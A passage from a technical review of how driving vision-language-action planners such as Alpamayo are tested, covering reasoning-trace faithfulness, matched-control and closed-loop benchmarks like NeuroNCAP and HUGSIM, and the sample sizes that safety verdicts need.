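NVIDIA tested whether reasoning traces and trajectories agree. *Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters. Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, raised the grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered agreement with the trajectory from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85.

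The agreement check converts the trajectory into simple actions and compares them with the behaviour in the trace. It doesn't measure whether the car stops before the obstacle, so a plan that slows too little may still count as agreeing. The reinforcement learning also appears to optimize the trajectories that the VLM outputs as tokens, while the car follows trajectories from the separate generator. This could help explain Alpamayo 1.5's low coherence on KITScenes.

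In NVIDIA's first closed-loop test, on 75 AlpaSim scenarios, the car left the road in 17% of scenarios without reasoning and 11% with it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, with uncertainties of 3 and 2 percentage points. NVIDIA reports the drop in close encounters as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scenario. The overview page gives this reduction as 35%, but in the paper that figure is for leaving the road. NVIDIA chose the scenarios for their dense traffic, and they may not include a stationary obstacle that requires a stop.

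*Alpamayo-R1* also reports that planning error on difficult recordings fell 12%, from 0.994 to 0.868 m. This measure takes the best of six trajectories, so a planner gets full credit even if only one of them brakes. The model card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the 12% figure, although NVIDIA measured it on the half-billion-parameter version.

The Alpamayo 1.5 model card gives an AlpaSim score of 0.81, while the overview page gives 1.37 without explaining the difference. If the score still means kilometres driven per incident, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, the planner leaves the road or comes too close to someone about once every kilometre.

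NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2, whose VLM has 32 billion parameters, about four times as many as Alpamayo 1.5's, but whose trajectory generator still has 2.3 billion. The trajectory generator's unchanged size may be why Alpamayo 2 was no better at braking in ReactBench-AD, although nobody has tested this explanation. NVIDIA presents the Alpamayo models as teachers for smaller planners that run in the car, and a planner trained to copy their trajectories could inherit their weakness in braking.

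### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two properties of a reasoning trace, either of which can occur without the other. A trace is functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the planner reached its decision.

One study compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, and a human judged whether each reasoning trace matched the scene. The trajectories often improved even when the trace stayed the same or got worse. Better driving after this training is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

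They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links in a planner's output, such as whether the scene description fits the image and whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. They rewarded their own planner for passing these checks as well as for matching the human driver. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from its training data, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% when the same planner was trained only to match the driver. The version trained only to match the driver had about 4% less trajectory error. Gemini judged these results and had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's biases. In an earlier check, Gemini's verdicts had matched the majority of four human judges on 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

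In the 66 scenes with added hazards, the trajectory responded appropriately in 31.8% of cases with the extra reward and 24.2% without it. The difference is about five scenes, so the improvement is small and may not be real.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect when a trace matches the plan but didn't influence it, as happened with OneVL on KITScenes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) instead changes the trace while keeping all other inputs fixed, but cautions that no single measure can determine whether a trace is faithful.

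### Training a planner to correct itself

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, trained a planner similar to Alpamayo-R1 to criticise its own plan. The planner first writes short, timed commands, such as accelerating for a few seconds and then keeping its speed. It then either generates the trajectory directly or critiques and revises the commands first. In one example, it notices a pedestrian crossing and revises its commands to slow down and wait.

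Peng and colleagues selected training examples by running an earlier version of the planner twice on each scene, once with its own commands and once with commands derived from the human drive. Where the human commands led to a clearly better trajectory, a larger VLM explained what was wrong with the planner's own. The table shows results for versions that received no route.

| Version | Error, best of six | Error, average of six | Collisions |
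|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.93 m | 1.83 m | 2.4% |
| Commands, no critique | 0.84 m | 1.62 m | 2.2% |
| Same, with extra training on the selected scenes | 0.79 m | 1.50 m | – |
| Critique when the planner chooses (15% of cases) | 0.77 m | 1.56 m | 1.9% |
| Critique every time | 0.93 m | 2.11 m | – |

The critique seems to help a little when the planner chooses when to use it. But extra training on the same scenes without the critique produced about two thirds of the improvement in the best trajectory over the commands-only version, and the average trajectory was slightly better than with the critique. Forcing a critique every time erased the whole gain because the revised commands were usually worse than the originals.

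More relevant to the binding gap, the best-of-six error fell from 0.84 to 0.48 m when Peng and colleagues supplied the human driver's commands. These commands reveal part of what the driver did next, but the planner could benefit only by following them. Its trajectories evidently depend strongly on its written commands, so a weak link between text and trajectory isn't inevitable in a VLA. The commands may work better than Alpamayo's traces because they specify when to brake. However, all these results come from open-loop tests on recorded drives, without counterfactual pairs.

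### Fine-tuning on converted dashcam videos

Another remedy is to train on more rare events. Many were recorded by only a single dashcam, while Alpamayo needs video from several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing views. It estimates the car's path from the video, uses estimated depth to project visible surfaces into the other cameras' views, and fills in the rest with a video-generation model.

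They tested the planners in AlpaSim on a set of 53 rare events that included work zones, cyclists and unusual vehicles.

| Planner | AlpaSim score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, original | 0.501 | 61.1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, original | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| R1 fine-tuned on 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| R1 fine-tuned with rare events, real camera views | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| R1 fine-tuned with rare events, generated views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
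| Same, with Waymo scenes added | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Generated views worked almost as well as real ones, which is encouraging for using dashcam video. But random recordings alone cut the collision rate from 58.8% to 11.1%, so most of the improvement did not come from rare events. It is unclear why random recordings helped so much, since NVIDIA had already trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving. The percentages also fit 17 or 18 scored cases better than 53. If so few were scored, a single collision would change the rate by almost 6 points.

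Adding rare events from Waymo improved the scores for cyclists, work zones and unusual vehicles but lowered the score at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in the data. NVIDIA's rare events include 62 examples of people directing traffic by hand, and the Waymo scenes include none.

The low collision rates after fine-tuning suggest that training can fix much of what goes wrong in these events. They don't show whether it closes the binding gap, because Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the planned distance now depends on the obstacle's distance. Ordinary recordings contain little data suitable for teaching that dependence. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for frames in which a car is still driving at speed toward a stationary obstacle in its path, and found only a handful.

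## What a test must contain to reveal these failures

No test so far combines real camera images, closed-loop driving, matched controls and a wide range of unfamiliar situations. A matched control is a second version of a scene that differs in one element. The table compares the main tests from the earlier sections with five that render new camera views from recorded drives: NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM, NavSafe, NAVSIM v2 and the test set from *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

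| Test | Images | Loop | Matched control | What is unfamiliar | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes scores | Real | Open | No | Very little | Whether the planner reacts to hazards |
| WOD-E2E | Real | Open | No | Rare events, some new cities | Whether the event caused the response |
| KITScenes LongTail | Real | Open | No | Rare events, weather, roads, cameras | Which change lowered the score |
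| ExceptionDrive | Real, with hazards added by an image editor | Open | Yes | 21 hazard tasks | Exact clearances |
| ReactBench-AD | Real, with rendered objects added | Open | Yes, pixel-exact | An obstacle close ahead | Braking that starts late but in time |
| Counterfactual check-up | Real, with pedestrians removed | Open | Yes | A new city, darkness | Braking that starts late but in time |
| interPlan | None (object positions) | Closed | No | Crashes, jaywalkers, roadworks | Whether the planner would recognise the hazard |
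| Shift & Drift | None (object positions) | Closed | For control noise only | New cities, steering and speed errors | Whether the planner would recognise the hazard |
| Fail2Drive | Synthetic | Closed | Yes | Objects, layouts, required behaviour | Failure rates on real roads |
| AlpaSim braking tests | Rendered from recordings | Closed | Yes | A stationary vehicle ahead | Reactions to other hazards |
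| Data flywheel | Rendered from recordings | Both | Yes | A hidden pedestrian, stop signs | Reactions to other hazards |
| NeuroNCAP | Rendered from recordings | Closed | No | Vehicles on a collision course | Reactions to pedestrians |
| HUGSIM | Rendered from recordings | Closed | No | Aggressive drivers, several datasets | Which change caused a failure |
| NavSafe | Rendered from recordings | Closed | No | 28 categories of safety event | Whether the event caused a failure |
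| NAVSIM v2 | Real and rendered | In between | No | A car displaced from its recorded path | Long chains of errors |

Only Fail2Drive, the AlpaSim braking tests and the data flywheel have both closed-loop driving and matched controls for their hazards. Fail2Drive's images are synthetic, the AlpaSim tests have only a few dozen scenes, and the flywheel covers only two situations, so a better protocol has to combine elements of several tests.

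### Eight steps and the reason for each

1. List the planner's training data, including the places, cameras and events in it. Without this list, nobody can tell which test scenes are unfamiliar to the planner. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving software openpilot, discloses that its training drives overlap with 68 of the 100 routes in one of its benchmarks, so its score there is weak evidence of generalization. The list will never be complete for a planner with a pretrained VLM, because, as Gerstenecker and colleagues point out, tracing everything in web data is impractical. Developers can still list the driving data.

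2. Pair every unfamiliar scene with a familiar twin, as Fail2Drive does. Otherwise a difficult junction can look like a failure to generalize. For a hazard, it is better to have two twins, one with an empty road and one with a familiar hazard. Suppose a planner avoids 20 out of 100 pedestrians and 18 out of 100 deer. The generalization gap is only 2 points, but comparing its plans with those for the empty road would show that it barely brakes for either. In open loop, pixel-exact edits give the closest match.

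3. Check that the scene is solvable. A collision that no driver could have avoided is no evidence against a planner. A rule-based expert that knows every object's position can show that there was enough time and room to react. The hazard must also be visible in the planner's own cameras early enough.

4. Include scenes that need no reaction, and measure progress in them. A planner that always brakes, or never sets off, will otherwise look very safe.

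5. Vary the speed and the distance. At a single distance, every planner may pass or every planner may fail, and neither result separates them. A range of distances also shows whether the planner brakes harder when it has less room.

6. Run the planner in closed loop, where it has to deal with its own errors and can't rely on the human driver's recorded speed. Löwens and colleagues tested DrivoR on 14 NAVSIM scenes in a simulator called RealEngine. In closed loop, its lead over two versions without cameras grew substantially, even though the drives were no longer than in open loop. After the first step, the speed input no longer came from the human driver. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, also describe planners with high open-loop scores that fail to carry their performance over to closed loop.

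7. Keep a sealed test set that nobody uses to train a planner, tune it or choose between versions. ROSE-Drive's developers revised its software using some of the Fail2Drive routes, so its later score there is partly a training result. The split should separate places as well as recordings, because planners can memorise streets.

8. Report results by type of shift, with the number of scenes for each. SimLingo's overall score on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, for example, hides its complete failure on the routes blocked by a wall. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists coarse closed-loop scores among the main problems in evaluating refined planners, along with saturated benchmarks and too few tests in real vehicles.

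### A worked design: the pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

Luo and colleagues followed most of these steps. They chose a situation absent from their nuScenes recordings, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They reconstructed 140 nuScenes scenes in 3D and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test set, and no recording appeared in more than one group.

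The sealed set has 200 pairs. The control version keeps the parked vehicle but leaves out the pedestrian, so the two versions look identical until the pedestrian appears. The difficulty depends on d, the time to collision at that moment. The car arrives at 4 m/s, gets half a second to react and should stop 1 m short of the pedestrian. That leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking, so the required deceleration is

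a = 4² / (2 × (4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3) m/s²

Luo and colleagues divided the 200 pairs equally among four ranges of d, which together span 1.10 to 2.00 seconds and correspond to decelerations from 5.7 to 1.6 m/s². They also required the pedestrian to be at least 50 pixels tall when first visible, and excluded scenes in which a rule-based expert would have to brake harder than 8 m/s². The design varies the time available but not the speed, so it follows only half of the fifth step.

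Luo and colleagues use the test to guide a training method, the "flywheel" in the title. In each round, they generate new scenarios, train the planner on the expert's driving in them, and measure its failure rate in each range of d on the development set. The ranges with more failures get a larger share of the next round's scenarios. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate on the sealed set was 75.1% with this method and 69.1% when every range got an equal share.

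They applied it to AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and LAW, a planner that has no language model and receives no ego status. The table shows open-loop results on the sealed set before training and after five rounds. "Collision-free" is the share of plans that avoid the pedestrian, starting half a second before the pedestrian appears. "Braking response" is the share of pairs in which, at the moment the pedestrian appears, the plan is more than 1 m shorter than in the control. "Control progress" is the planned distance in the control scenes, as a share of the expert's.

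| Planner | Collision-free | Braking response | Control progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 26.1% | 9.0% | 75.1% |
| AutoVLA, after | 57.9% | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| ReCogDrive, before | 39.0% | 4.5% | 88.4% |
| ReCogDrive, after | 76.5% | 18.5% | 73.3% |
| LAW, before | 96.7% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| LAW, after | 79.1% | 55.0% | 87.2% |

The original LAW hardly moved, but without the control scenes it would look like by far the safest planner, and training would seem to have made it worse. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing down before they reached the parked vehicle, which the expert also does whether or not anyone is behind it. This is sensible, but it isn't a reaction to a pedestrian, and the collision-free rate alone can't distinguish the two.

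LAW learned to react to the pedestrian far more often than either VLA. LAW has no speed input, which may have helped by removing the shortcut of extending the car's current motion. However, Luo and colleagues updated all of LAW's parameters and kept part of each VLA frozen, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

Training ReCogDrive without any control scenes raised its collision-free rate to 94.4% but cut control progress to 22.4%, because the planner learned to brake indiscriminately. A separate measure of unnecessary braking rose only from 0.3% to 5.0%, missing most of the change because it covers only the first half second of each plan. Progress over the whole plan was the more useful measure.

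### Open-loop gains that disappeared in closed loop

Luo and colleagues then ran 163 of the sealed pairs in closed loop. The pedestrian starts walking when the car reaches a certain position instead of at a fixed time, so a slow planner can't avoid the pedestrian just by arriving late. A passage is safe if the car gets past the crossing point without a collision or another serious error, such as leaving the route. The "closed-loop training" rows give results after two more rounds in which the planner drove in the simulator and learned from the expert's corrections.

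| Planner and stage | Hits the pedestrian | Safe passage | Control progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 35.6% | 59.5% | 94.8% |
| AutoVLA, open-loop training | 74.9% | 22.7% | 97.8% |
| AutoVLA, closed-loop training | 12.3% | 78.5% | 91.5% |
| ReCogDrive, original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 74.7% |
| ReCogDrive, open-loop training | 9.8% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| ReCogDrive, closed-loop training | 4.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
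| LAW, original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| LAW, open-loop training | 0.0% | 22.7% | 98.5% |
| LAW, closed-loop training | 1.8% | 42.3% | 96.2% |

Open-loop training more than doubled AutoVLA's collision-free rate in the open-loop test, but also more than doubled its collisions in closed loop. This is the clearest case for the sixth step, because the planner, the hazard and the source scenes are the same in both tests. ReCogDrive improved in both, and the open-loop scores did not indicate which planner would get worse in closed loop.

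Luo and colleagues also put ReCogDrive in a Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park, where they pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. The original planner passed safely in one of five trials, the version with open-loop training in four, and the version with closed-loop training in two. The closed-loop version had done better than the open-loop version in the simulator. One possible reason they give for the reversal is that the simulator executes only the first half second of each plan, so closed-loop training may neglect the rest. With only five trials each, the reversal could also be due to chance.

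The sealed set is not fully independent of the planners' training data. Luo and colleagues took its scenes from the official nuScenes validation split, so the planners may have been trained on many of the same streets, although the arrangements of pedestrians and parked vehicles are new.

Their second task, stopping at stop signs, has a smaller test. The share of correct stops rose from 10.0% to 89.7% for AutoVLA and from zero to 66.7% for ReCogDrive, but the sealed set includes only two intersections where the car has to stop, with ten separate approaches. The control scenes, in which the stop sign applies to the other road, can reveal unnecessary stops, but they come from different intersections and so aren't matched to the scenes that require a stop.

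When the planners learned this task after the pedestrian task, they kept most of the earlier skill. ReCogDrive's collision-free rate fell from 76.5% to 73.3% and AutoVLA's from 57.9% to 56.9%. However, they stopped correctly less often than when they started from their original versions, in 35.8% of cases for ReCogDrive and 59.9% for AutoVLA. In a separate experiment, ReCogDrive's error on ordinary nuScenes scenes rose by 41% when it trained for the pedestrian task without ordinary recordings. A test of a repaired planner should therefore include its previous tasks and ordinary driving.

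### How many scenes a verdict needs

A small matched test can prove that a planner has a problem, but it can't prove that a planner is safe. In AlpaSim, Alpamayo 1.5 hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of 24 scenes and never hit the same vehicle when it drove on. The 11 scenes without a collision in either version don't help to tell the versions apart. If stopping the vehicle made no difference, each of the other 13 would be equally likely to have its collision in either version. The probability that all 13 fall on the same side is

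p = 2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002

That is strong evidence that the stopped vehicle caused the collisions. Six such scenes would have been enough for the usual 5% threshold, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is about 0.03.

The same planner had no collisions in the 24 scenes when its trajectory was pushed towards a stop. If the true collision rate is r, the chance of 24 clean scenes is (1 − r)²⁴, which stays above 5% for any r up to about 12%. The result therefore can't rule out collisions in about one of every eight or nine scenes of this kind. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 scenes without a collision, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

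Suppose a planner is tested on pairs of familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same scene, and it fails only on the unfamiliar version in 25% of pairs and only on the familiar one in 5%. The test needs nearly 60 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and each type of shift needs its own set of pairs. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs for 17 classes, or about six per class, which is enough to expose a total failure but not a moderate weakness. In the counterfactual check-up, it would have taken over a thousand frames to determine how some planners react to pedestrians.

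These calculations assume independent scenes. Luo and colleagues' open-loop test bases its main measure on 1,089 plans from only 20 reconstructed places. If those plans were independent, AutoVLA's original collision-free rate of 26.1% would have a margin of about ±2.6 points. Luo and colleagues resampled whole places and got a range of 21.4% to 31.1%, which is almost twice as wide, so the 1,089 plans give about as much precision as 300 independent ones. Running the same scene with 100 random seeds has the same problem, because it measures that scene precisely without adding any others.

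There are too few van trials to establish even a large difference between planners. If the original planner and the version with open-loop training were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as one success against four about 21% of the time. The trials are still valuable as a check on the simulator, since they involve a real camera, real brakes and a planner that takes 0.8 seconds to respond.

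### NeuroNCAP: crashes built from nuScenes drives

Closed-loop tests need images from wherever the planner takes the car, but a recording has images only from the path the human drove. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) solves this with a neural radiance field, a network that learns from one recorded drive what the scene looks like from nearby positions. The simulator renders the camera images, the planner outputs a trajectory, and a controller converts it into steering and acceleration. A simple model of the car's motion then computes its new position, and the cycle repeats.

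One test places another vehicle on a collision course in 14 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes. This vehicle is stationary in the lane, driving towards the tested car on the wrong side of the road, or crossing from the side. If the tested car keeps its speed and steering, the two collide after about 4 seconds. Each scenario runs 100 times with small changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. There are no pedestrians because the renderer can handle only rigid objects.

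The scoring follows Euro NCAP, the European safety rating for new cars, which gives full points for avoiding a crash and partial points for reducing the impact speed enough. A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ)

where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. Braking that reduces an impact from 10 to 4 m/s scores 2.4.

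Ljungbergh and colleagues also tested a simple rule that drives at a constant speed and brakes when UniAD detects an object less than 2 seconds ahead. The table also includes a 7-billion-parameter VLA from *Reasoning-VLA* (2025). "Adjusted" means that a final step moves the plan away from detected road users.

| Planner | Score | Collisions | With a stationary vehicle | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
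| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 69.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, adjusted | 1.84 | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD | 0.66 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, adjusted | 2.75 | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Reasoning-VLA | 2.25 | 59.4% | – | – | – |

Reasoning-VLA does far better than the unadjusted planners, but it collides more often than adjusted VAD, a 2023 planner without a language model. It also scores below the braking rule, which collides more often but at lower speeds. The figures come from separate papers, so small differences in how the test was run may affect the comparison. *Reasoning-VLA* also reports that tuning on nuScenes alone reduced closed-loop performance, and attributes this to the planner fitting that small dataset too closely.

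NeuroNCAP is now a common test for LLM-based planners, including *ColaVLA* (2025) and *AutoVLA-D* (2026). *AutoVLA-D* describes L2 error on nuScenes as nearly saturated at about 0.30 m, which makes the closed-loop results more informative. The planner in *ImagiDrive* (2025) generates images of the coming scene and uses them to revise its plan. This raised its NeuroNCAP score by 0.62 in one version and 0.38 in another.

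### HUGSIM, NAVSIM v2 and NavSafe

*HUGSIM* (2024) represents a street as millions of small coloured blobs, called 3D Gaussians, which render much faster than a neural radiance field. Its scenes come from nuScenes and three other datasets. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) counts 436 HUGSIM scenarios: 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme. In the easy ones, other vehicles are mostly absent or follow the recording. In the hard and extreme ones, an aggressive driver repeatedly predicts the planner's path and picks a trajectory to hit it. The resulting collision may be unavoidable, so it is weak evidence against the planner unless an expert could have escaped.

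At each moment, HUGSIM scores a planner zero if it collides or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise gives it a weighted average of time to collision and comfort. The HD-Score is the average of these scores over the drive, multiplied by the share of the route completed. A planner that drives perfectly and then stops halfway therefore scores 50%. The world-action model in *Latent-WAM++*, trained on NAVSIM and tested on HUGSIM without further training, completed 47.0% of the route on average and had an HD-Score of 30.1%.

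*VLG-Drive* (2026) compares several NAVSIM-trained systems on 420 HUGSIM scenarios. VGGDrive, which generates its trajectory with a VLM, scored lowest on staying on the road and completing the route. DVGT-2, which plans from scene geometry alone, scored lowest on collisions and time to collision. This fits the pattern of language models recognising hazards better than they control a car, but the comparison covers only two planners, which differ in many ways.

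HUGSIM doesn't always require a reaction to traffic. Löwens and colleagues report that on its nuScenes scenes, the version of DrivoR that drives from stored features instead of cameras had an HD-Score of 32.2%, against 36.4% for the normal version. Matched controls would expose cases like this, where a planner that can't see the traffic scores close to one that can, even in closed loop and over drives of up to 56 seconds.

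*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how NAVSIM v2 renders views in advance, from a range of positions, headings and speeds around the recorded path, instead of running a full simulation. The planner plans first from the real images and then from the rendered ones, and the score gives the most weight to the views closest to where its first plan would have taken it. This tests whether a planner can recover from being half a metre off course, but the planner never drives through a series of its own decisions.

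*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) distinguishes two NAVSIM v2 benchmarks, navtest and navhard. Both benchmarks extend the original PDMS to cover traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. *AutoVLA-D* reports a navtest score of 86.8 for its VLA and 85.3 for an earlier VLA. Navtest is mostly ordinary driving, so these scores provide little evidence about how the models handle rare hazards.

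NavSafe is the closest thing to a broad closed-loop test for planners trained on NAVSIM, because its scenes come from nuPlan, the source of NAVSIM's recordings. In the procedure that *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes, the car follows the recording for 2 seconds, then the planner drives until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Every planner runs with the same random seeds, and each event counts equally in the final score, regardless of how many valid runs it has.

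*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the imitation-only version of ReCogDrive succeeded in 29.4% of NavSafe's 280 scenarios. A method for steering it towards better trajectories raised this to 31.1%. If each scenario counted once, the first figure would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the gain may be due to chance. An error of that size would not explain the low success rate itself. The rate contrasts with a PDMS of about 86 on ordinary NAVSIM scenes, although the two scores measure different things. Without matched controls, it is hard to tell how many of the failures come from the safety events and how many from closed-loop driving itself.

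*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates its images instead of reconstructing a recorded street. The benchmark has 300 interactive scenarios covering 8 rare types. A generator can produce scenes that no car has filmed, but it does not make the seventh and eighth steps easier, and it adds another possible source of unrealistic images.

### When the renderer causes the failure

Rendered views become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path. *HUGSIM* shows that two earlier renderers visibly distort the road when the view shifts sideways, as it would in a lane change. One of them, NeuRAD, is the renderer in NeuroNCAP. In closed loop, such distortions can compound. A planner that drifts slightly sees bent lane markings, follows them and drifts further, and the test records that it left the road.

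HUGSIM reduces the distortion by keeping each patch of ground almost flat. It also has to remove stray blobs floating above the road. It registers a crash with the background when enough blobs lie inside the car's outline, so stray blobs could trigger a crash where there is no obstacle.

Even with perfect rendering, test results can be misleading if the camera layout is unfamiliar to the planner, which is why Theodoridis and colleagues avoided nuScenes scenes. HUGSIM renders every scene with the nuScenes camera layout, but many of the planners tested on it were trained on NAVSIM. A low score for VGGDrive may therefore partly reflect the unfamiliar layout.

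Ljungbergh and colleagues checked their renderer by replaying the original drives with rendered images in place of the real ones. The error at 3 seconds rose only from 1.16 to 1.24 m for UniAD and from 1.01 to 1.16 m for VAD. They also measured how often each planner detected the inserted vehicle. For a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m away, the detection rate was 97% for UniAD and 100% for VAD.

The braking rule is the best of the checks. With the same rendered images and UniAD's own detections, the car hit the stationary vehicle in 9.6% of runs under this rule, compared with 87.8% under UniAD's unadjusted plans. The images were therefore good enough for the car to detect the vehicle and stop, and most of UniAD's collisions must come from its planning. The check is less conclusive for side collisions because VAD detected only 64% of crossing vehicles at 15 to 25 m, partly because some were outside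 its sideways detection range.

Most VLAs don't output a list of detected objects, so a separate detector has to do the second check. Theocharous and colleagues report that the vehicles they inserted remained detectable in over 95% of unobstructed views from 5 to 35 m. A test should also include some hazards in unedited images, as ReactBench-AD does.

Matched controls also help here, because both versions of a rendered scene have the same blurred buildings and bent kerbs, so these can't explain why a planner fails in only one of them. The controls don't cancel errors in the hazard itself, such as a missing shadow, and in closed loop the two drives diverge as soon as the planner reacts. Luo and colleagues discarded training scenes if the pedestrian appeared at the wrong time, was under 25 pixels tall or was missed by a standard person detector. Without those checks, ReCogDrive's collision-free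 rate rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, but its braking response fell from 16.5% to 9.5%, because it slowed down earlier in general instead of reacting to the pedestrian.
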